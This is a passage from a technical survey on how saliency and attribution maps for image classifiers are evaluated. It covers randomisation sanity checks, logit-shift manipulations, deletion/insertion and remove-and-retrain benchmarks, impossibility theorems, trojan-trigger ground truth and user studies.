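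In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) doubt that rank-one convergence fully explains these rules, since guided backpropagation and RectGrad do not multiply non-negative matrices. They propose one explanation for all the rules: removing negative terms during the backward pass makes each layer's relevance more like that layer's activations, and finally more like the image. In their experiments with VGG16, the resemblance grew as they applied such a rule to more layers.

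Their theory also predicts that randomising the late layers and deleting them should affect the maps differently, because random weights still allow the relevance to line up with the activations. When they set most of the late weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer, the maps lost much of their content. The maps therefore do respond to some changes in the later layers. But removing most of a layer is a much cruder change than exchanging "dog" for "cat", and the maps still don't reflect that exchange.

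Zheng and colleagues suggest reading the maps as showing the information the network uses, not as scores for the pixels. That reading fits the evidence better, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that a bright pixel supports the class named in the caption.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A trained network and a random one can also produce similar maps because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the rest is black. Similar maps may reflect the task rather than a fault in the method.

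They designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should use different parts of the image. In one, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet18 to classify only the object from the espresso's group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for the original pretrained network. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the guided backpropagation maps again differed clearly from those of a random network.

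These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training, but they do not show that it depends on the class. Fine-tuning can change the convolutional layers so that they stop responding to baboons, and Nie and colleagues' account predicts that the baboon would then vanish from the guided map. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks and judged the maps by eye. They did not compare maps for two classes in the same network, where the method fails most clearly. Still, they are right that a failed test concerns a particular combination of method, network and task, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) repeats the point.

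Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop relevance propagation, which does badly in such rankings, but their main argument is easy to check. One factor of the SSIM for two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the result is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks already resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

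Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact, so a faithful map should not change completely:

- **Lower layers.** If the trained lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake or a lawn, no later layer can use it, random or not. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, such areas stayed unmarked with all five sets of random weights they show.
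- **Skip connections.** Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their earlier values, and the relevance map barely changed, because much of the signal bypassed that layer.
- **Large activations.** Units with large values tend to dominate the next layer even if its weights are random. If a group of units has values at least ten times as large as those of an equally big group, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the smaller values a chance of at most about 3% of contributing more.

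The skip connections are the most convincing case, because the network's output did stay similar there. The importance of large activations is less certain. Zheng and colleagues computed maps from only the smallest 10% of the active units in a late layer of VGG16 and got almost the same result as with the largest 10%, so large activations can't be the only reason the maps persist.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects the map, but that a larger effect does not mean the method is better. None of their objections explains why an intact network would produce nearly identical maps for two classes. Noise would make the maps less similar, and only the logit being explained differs between them. Comparing maps for two classes is therefore a useful check, and it requires only one more backward pass.

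In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents in a later version. Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised at once. It assumes that a trained network produces a more orderly map than a random one.

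The efficient version avoids the bias towards noise, since a map that is already noisy cannot become much more complex. But it does not identify which layers have little effect on a method's map. It might also score guided backpropagation too highly. When the network is randomised, that method's map changes from a drawing of the object into a detailed copy of the whole image, which is probably more complex, although neither map depends much on the class.

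Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original weight test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret, randomising its layers from the deepest to the shallowest. The maps changed considerably. Their rank correlations with the original maps were low, and their ordinary correlations were somewhat higher. This is encouraging for HiT's own maps, although noisy maps would also produce low correlations, and the result does not show how relevance propagation or guided backpropagation behave in ordinary transformers.

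### Maps that change when the decision does not

The opposite fault is a map that differs between two classifiers that always make the same decisions. Maps of a single logit can have this fault because, as the previous section noted, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If f_k(x) is the logit for class k and g(x) is any function of the image, the change is:

f_k(x) → f_k(x) + g(x)

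Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor exp(g(x)) cancels out, but it adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. Since g can be any differentiable function, the gradient map can become almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret made this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020).

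Take two pixels, a and b, with logits of 3a − 2b for "dog" and a + b for "cat", and add g = 5b − 3a to both:

| | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, −2) | (0, 3) |
| Cat | (1, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| Dog minus cat | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |

Before the change, pixel a seems to support "dog" and pixel b seems to oppose it. Afterwards, b seems to support "dog" and a seems to have no effect. Yet the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. The last row doesn't change, because g cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

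This matters even if nobody has tampered with the network. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of g, and a network may end up with any of them. A logit's gradient correctly describes that logit, but it is misleading when read as an explanation of the decision, which also depends on the other logits.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem with Grad-CAM on VGG19. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, the heatmap for a soccer ball computed from the logit highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while the heatmap computed from the probability did not change.

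Oh and Noh alter the map with a simple change to the weights of a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer and feeds the averages to a linear layer. Adding a constant Δ to one channel's weight for every class shifts all the logits by the same amount, Δ times that channel's average, so the probabilities do not change. But the class activation map, which is the weighted sum of the channels, changes by Δ times the whole channel. A positive Δ brightens the map wherever the channel is active, and a large negative Δ can erase a highlighted region. In their example, the probability of "bee eater", a kind of bird, stays at 0.3 as the map changes.

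Oh and Noh propose adding a second output layer that learns a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and computing the heatmaps from that layer. Its outputs do not pass through softmax, so adding the same amount to every class score would change them, and training can correct such a shift. To test the heatmaps, they multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured how far the class score fell on average. A smaller fall is better. With the new layer, the fall for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 shrank from 56.1% to 10.0% on photographs of cars, but only from 38.9% to 35.7% on birds. For Layer-CAM, a related method, it grew from 37.2% to 41.6% on birds.

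The main difficulty is that the original output layer still makes the decision, while the heatmap explains the new layer, which may weigh the channels differently. Explaining the difference between two logits, or the probability, avoids the shift without another classifier, but the map then depends on the competing classes.

Logit differences protect against only some manipulations. Researchers have altered images so that the attribution map changes substantially while the prediction stays nearly the same. Others have altered the network. Sixt and colleagues cite Viering and colleagues, who could change Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily by slightly modifying the architecture, and Slack and colleagues, who built a biased classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. If the person presenting a plausible heatmap also controls the network or the images, the heatmap is therefore weak evidence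 that the classifier is sound.

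## Whether the highlighted pixels drive the decision

The most direct check on an attribution map is to change the pixels it marks and run the classifier again. The three-pixel network has a score of 1 and the map (2, −0.8, −0.2). Setting its pixels to zero one at a time gives these results:

| Pixel | Contribution | Score without the pixel | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
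| x₂ | −0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| x₃ | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The signs match the map, but the sizes differ. The first pixel's contribution of 2 is five times the drop of 0.4 because h₁ reaches zero before x₁ is fully black.

No complete map of this image can match its removal effects, because the three drops add up to −0.8 and the entries of a complete map must add up to 1. The drops don't add up to the score because the effect of removing one pixel depends on which others are present. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 0.4 and removing x₂ raises it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 1. A map divides up an existing score, so it need not match a removal test, which measures the effect of one particular change to the image.

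### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers still rely on removal tests to compare attribution methods, because the tests don't require a correct map. The deletion test ranks the N pixels by attribution, blanks them one after another from the highest down, and records the class probability p after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores as averages over all the steps:

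Deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ p(image with its top k pixels blanked)

Insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ p(blank image with the top k pixels restored)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so the maps (2, −0.8, −0.2) and (100, −5, −1) get the same scores.

The two tests can favour different maps. The table shows the results of both tests on the three-pixel network, using the network's score instead of a probability and black as the blank value.

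| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed map: x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.47 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| Absolute values: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 2, 1.2, 1 | 1.40 |
| Alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0): x₂, x₁, x₃ | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.8, 1.2, 1 | 1.00 |

Of the six possible orders, ranking pixels by absolute value performs best on deletion and ranking them by the signed map performs best on insertion, so neither result is a fluke. Deletion identifies pixels whose removal sharply lowers the score, while insertion identifies pixels that produce a high score on their own.

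The same disagreement occurs with real classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) gives an example with four maps of one photograph. Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients, had the best deletion score, 0.01, but an insertion score of only 0.58. Blur-IG had the best insertion score, 0.70. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which evaluates maps for networks that outline objects, found that insertion tended to favour broader maps, and it does not rank methods by insertion alone.

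Deletion scores also depend on how confident the classifier was at the start. If the probability falls steadily from 0.9 to zero, the average is about 0.45. If it falls just as steadily from 0.3, the average is about 0.15, which looks three times as good even though the pixel ranking was no better. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) deals with this by comparing only detections with a similar starting confidence.

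### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A photograph with thousands of blackened pixels looks like nothing in the training data, so the classifier may lose confidence because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels were important. The drop in confidence also depends on the fill value, as the breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows. It tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It removed patches in four ways, three of which replaced the patch with black, white or the scan's own minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needed no fill value. The table shows deletion scores for three of the attribution methods and for removing patches in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention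 weights across layers with gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. Even random removal lowered the average confidence close to one third, the level of a guess among three classes, so a good map had little room to do better. With attention masking, all the methods beat the random order. A researcher who had tried only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps worked.

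The study also averaged each method's maps over the three classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the score for a random order, so most of its advantage came from class-specific information. This is good evidence for Grad-CAM, but the classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, and the methods might rank differently with a more accurate classifier.

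Attention masking can't be used on convolutional networks. Nieradzik and colleagues instead change pixels by a few brightness levels out of 255, using the gradient to choose changes that lower the class probability. The altered images look almost normal. SmoothGrad scored best of 16 methods tested on 15 combinations of network and dataset. Of the evaluation measures they compared, only theirs passed all their checks with deliberately meaningless maps. But it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel more than how much each pixel contributes to it. A very small change of fixed size to a pixel lowers the score in proportion to the size of that pixel's gradient, so the ideal ranking is close to a ranking by absolute gradient. This favors methods that average gradients, such as SmoothGrad.

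### Removing pixels and retraining

Another remedy is to train a new classifier on damaged images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. This shows that the damaged photographs still contained most of the information, even though the original network could not use it.

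Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the method's favour.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which 4 were informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

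The table shows ImageNet accuracy after retraining, averaged over five networks. VarGrad resembles SquareGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
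| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SquareGrad | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

Removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by any of the three basic methods reduced accuracy less than removing 90% at random. SmoothGrad was no better. On photographs of food, a network still reached 83.14% accuracy without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, compared with 84.54% on intact photographs. SquareGrad and VarGrad did far better than random selection on all three datasets.

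The basic methods failed partly because they ranked pixels by signed values, which put those with large negative attributions last. Squaring the attributions, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, moved these methods slightly past the random ranking. For guided backpropagation on ImageNet, it improved the result by more than eight percentage points with 90% of pixels removed. But squaring alone explains only a small part of SquareGrad's success.

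ROAR also has a basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It tests a newly trained network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their ears. If the ears are removed from the training data, the new network can learn to use the snout, and its accuracy may hardly fall even though the map was right. A large drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than a small one.

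Results on smaller images were more favourable. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, but Grad-CAM and several other methods found important pixels. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have had an advantage, and smoothing the maps from its own method improved their result.

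### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining can also make the score misleading. Suppose an object is always on the left for one class and on the right for another. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a grey patch where the object was. The new network can learn the class from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the patches reveal. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that marked the removed pixels. It never saw any part of the photographs, yet with one method's masks its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals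 about another. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy after retraining. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third could cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image. With a constant fill colour, a small network could tell removed pixels from original ones almost without error.

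Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. A good method should do well in both tests. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

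| Rankings compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad ranked worst of four related methods under one removal order and best under the other. With ROAD's fill, it ranked best under both. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD omits it and evaluates one method in 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. ROAD's results are much more consistent across the two removal orders, but two tests can agree and still share a bias.

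One such bias favors blurry maps. Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, because the blur uses only the map. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred nine kinds of map on three datasets and tested them at three removal levels, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them and the average ROAD result in 78.

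The reason is probably the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, a new network reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when the missing half was a randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask depends on any classifier. A few scattered pixels are enough to reconstruct a bird, but a large hole may hide it completely. The shape of the removed area may also explain some of the success of SquareGrad and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

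Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map gets a better score by losing all its information about the model. There are two inputs, both coin flips, and the class always equals the first. The map is (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on which input the model uses. If both maps are replaced with (3, 2.9), the map is the same for every model. But the first input now always has the larger value, so the test removes it, the retrained network can only guess, and the map gets a perfect score.

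A blurred map can still be more useful, even though it contains less information. In the earlier stripe image, averaging neighbouring contributions made the whole texture positive, which represents the evidence better than alternating signs do. If blurring improves a map's ROAR or ROAD score, the cause could be this better representation or the shape of the removed region, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

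### Meaningless maps and maps built for the test

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) checked evaluation measures by applying them to an uninformative map, with the value 0.5 at every pixel except for one 0 and one 1. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One measure, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by its heatmap, as Oh and Noh's test does. On this measure, the uninformative map did about as well as real attribution methods, because multiplying by 0.5 only dims the picture. Oh and Noh's gains may therefore partly reflect how much of the photograph their heatmaps left visible. Another measure, ROAD, correctly gave the uninformative map a low score.

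Domeniconi and colleagues also created images in which the pixels that identify the class are known. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class so that only the shape could predict the class. The networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers compared the maps from ten attribution methods with the true shapes, then checked which evaluation measures agreed with that comparison. Average Drop agreed least, and their own measure, which combines ROAD with two others, agreed best. On a separate set of artificial birds, their measure and ROAD did about equally well. ROAD therefore has some independent support, at least for classifiers that rely on one compact object.

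Some newer methods optimise the removal scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce pixel rankings with good deletion and insertion scores for a given classifier. This ties the maps to the classifier's responses, and they follow object boundaries closely. But good scores are then weaker evidence that the highlighted pixels drive the decision, because the second network was trained to produce them. Schinagl and colleagues had to take steps against pixel-level shortcuts during training.

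*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of regions instead of ranking every pixel. Its method, TRACE, samples sets of a fixed size, runs the model on each masked image, then samples more sets like the most successful ones. This can find regions that matter only in combination, which a method that adds the best region at each step may miss. In tests on two models that answer questions about pictures, applying a single mask corrected 94.44% of one model's wrong answers and 96.00% of the other's. The regions TRACE finds clearly affect the answer. But because it tries many masks and keeps the one with the strongest effect, those regions may not be the only set that would work, or the set the model relied on when given the full picture.

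A map can also be unreliable because tiny changes to the image alter it. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) add noise to an image many times and mark a pixel as important only if it reliably stays among the highest-ranked ones. Their procedure guarantees, with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the mark. They then delete the marked pixels and record how far the classifier's confidence falls. Of the 12 methods they tested on five ImageNet networks, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE offered the best balance of stability, localisation and deletion results. Stability is not always an advantage for relevance propagation, because some of its rules produce nearly the same map for every class.

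### When a complete map is no better than a guess

Suppose someone wants to know whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution maps cannot reliably answer this question. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements.
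- **The baseline is far enough away.** It must lie outside the range of brightness that the question is about. A black baseline usually does.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in any chosen way near the image and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The idea of the proof is visible with a single pixel. Its brightness is 0.8, the baseline is black, and two models have these scores, with straight lines in between:

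| Brightness | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score of model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at black, which is 0.5 for both models. But brightening the pixel raises A's score and lowers B's, so the attribution alone doesn't show which model produced it. The attribution can also change without any change in how the models behave near the actual image. For example, if both models had a score of 1 at black, their attributions would be −0.5.

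For any two behaviours that a user might want to distinguish, such as responding to a pixel and ignoring it, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a pair of models that behave differently but have the same map. If a user applies any rule for inferring the behaviour from the map, its guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1. A coin flip also reaches 1, because it is right half the time on each kind.

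This worst-case result shows that the map alone provides no guarantee, though it may still be useful for some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. For simple curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

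They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and used the attributions to predict whether the output would rise and whether it would change much. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. On some tabular datasets, such as credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance. The image tests covered only ten sampled pixels at a time, and a single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier, so these tests are weaker evidence about heatmaps that highlight a whole dog. The theorem, however, extends to groups of inputs.

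The theorem does not rule out using the gradient for a small enough change, where it gives the right answer by definition. The theorem also does not apply to simpler models such as the ReLU networks without biases that Hesse and colleagues propose. In these networks, integrated gradients from black equals the pixel's value times its gradient, so it has the same sign as the gradient for any pixel that isn't black. Such a network cannot behave one way near the image and another way on the path from black, so it does not meet the third condition.

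The most general option is to query the model directly. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, a user can alter the watermark and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes it takes to find an effect. If the output can change by at most L per unit of brightness, and changing the pixel by up to δ moves the output by at least ε at some point, then n queries detect this with a probability of at least

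1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and they never report an effect that isn't there. If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance. For a watermark of ten pixels, where all combinations of changes could matter, they estimate about 20,000. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach works for specific questions about small regions, not for producing a full map. A user who only wants to know what happens when plain grey replaces the watermark needs just one more run.

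*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result: no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides between every pair of inputs, not that the attributions add up to the score. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between models. Photographs easily meet the condition of strong correlation. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10.

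### Maps that cannot distinguish "and" from "or"

A classifier might need both stripes and a horse's outline to recognise a zebra, or it might need only one of them. An attribution map can look the same in both cases. Take two inputs that are both present, (1, 1), and a baseline of (0, 0). A complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike gives these results for three logical rules, where XOR means "exactly one of the two":

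| Rule | Output | Map | Output if either input is removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | −2 |

The maps for AND and OR are identical, but removing one input changes AND's output from 1 to 0 and leaves OR's at 1. For XOR, the map is blank although the output depends on both inputs. The last column distinguishes all three rules by assigning one number to the pair of inputs, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

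In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested this on networks trained on 21 datasets, which they built from AND, OR and XOR rules with added inputs that had no effect on the answer. The data were short sequences of numbers, not images, so the researchers could list every possible sequence and work out which values each answer required. Their main results come from networks that classified every test case correctly. They applied 14 attribution methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, and counted how often a necessary input ranked below an irrelevant one.

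None of the methods captured all the necessary information in every situation. Many had more trouble when several inputs were needed together than when any one of them was enough. Scores for pairs of inputs distinguished the logical relations better, but they are hard to use for images. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has more than a billion pairs of pixels, and a heatmap has no obvious way to display them.

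The ambiguity also affects removal tests. Under an OR rule, either of two inputs is enough to produce the classification. When both are present, deleting the top-ranked one does not change the output, so a correct map looks wrong until the other is deleted too.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the evidence a classifier learns to use. An earlier section described classifiers that had to rely on a watermark because the original labels were random. Casper and colleagues (2023) used trojans instead. A trojan is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. A correct map should mark the trigger.

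One study tested 16 attribution methods from a standard software library and measured the average absolute difference between each map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. The exception was occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had introduced a decade earlier.

The comparison with a blank map is harsh on faint background values. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an error of 0.05. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has an average value of 0.06 everywhere else has an error of 0.057, so it scores worse than the blank map even though any reader would see the trigger at once. But Casper points out that a map could beat the blank one by marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else. The result shows that most maps contain a lot of attribution away from the known cause,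 but not that people would overlook the trigger.

Occlusion's success makes sense because covering the trigger switches off the hidden rule, and the method measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. It would work less well on an image with two triggers if either were enough to activate the rule.

### Whether heatmaps help people

Many user studies ask people for their opinion of a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. They said whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure which maps people like, and a tidy map of a wrong decision could get high ratings on both questions.

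*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a more demanding design. Its 200 participants looked at heatmaps of photographs containing at least two objects and had to work out which object each map was supposed to explain. They learned the answer only afterwards. This tests whether a map distinguishes between classes, and guided backpropagation, for instance, would probably fail. But a person can name the highlighted object without learning anything about how the model recognises it.

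If an attribution map explains a classifier, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the classifier's answers for new images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested this. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, depending on their group, its attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images. One experiment, with 242 participants, used a classifier with a known bias, where a good explanation ought to help. Another used a task that untrained people find difficult, so participants had to learn the classifier's strategy from the explanations. People acted on the explanations even when they were uninformative, and as a result predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no explanation.

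Hase and Bansal (2020), Adebayo and colleagues in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), and Denain and Steinhardt (2022) also studied whether attributions and similar tools help predict how a network will respond to certain inputs. Some methods usually failed, and others succeeded only occasionally.

Some studies have found attributions useful. The lung-scan study from an earlier section reported more accurate diagnoses with heatmaps, though it did not test whether the radiologists understood the classifier better. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) gave people attributions for the words in a text and found that these helped them rewrite the text so that a language classifier misclassified it. People could check each idea immediately by running the classifier on the new text, so a misleading attribution wasted only one attempt. The method took a lot of human effort and found only mistakes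 on texts close to the original.

Casper argues that users might learn as much from looking through a classifier's answers on test images and noticing what the mistakes have in common as they would from heatmaps. In early 2023, he knew of no study comparing the two approaches. Without that comparison, a trial in which users do better with heatmaps than with no explanation doesn't show that heatmaps help more than a few extra examples would.

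## Attribution to hidden units and networks designed for decomposition

Many of the failures described so far arise only from dividing the score among individual pixels. In the three-pixel network, for example, brightening the whole image changes every value in the pixel map but neither hidden unit's contribution. One alternative is to attribute the score to hidden units and use pixels only to illustrate what those units respond to. Another is to redesign the network so that its calculation divides more cleanly among the pixels.

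### Grouping channels into modes

Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients to calculate how much every hidden unit in ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit for each of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. They then added up the contributions within each channel to produce a table for each layer, with a row for every channel and a column for every photograph. The calculation took about four hours for 16 layers on one graphics processor.

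In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased with depth. A channel can therefore respond strongly to a photograph but contribute little to the classifier's output.

To find channels that act together, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each column of the table from a few recurring patterns, or "modes":

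c ≈ Dz

Here c lists the channels' contributions for one photograph, each column of D is a mode, and z gives the strength of each mode. Most entries of z are zero. For example, if four channels contribute (2, 1, 1, 3), the autoencoder might rebuild this as the sum of the modes (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3).

The autoencoder had three times as many modes as the layer had channels, and it reproduced about 85% of the variation in the contributions. It used only positive contributions, so the modes don't show which channels count against a class. Although it was trained without class labels, its modes matched ImageNet classes better than individual channels did. In the intermediate layers, they also matched the classes better than modes computed from activations did.

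### Removing or keeping a mode's channels

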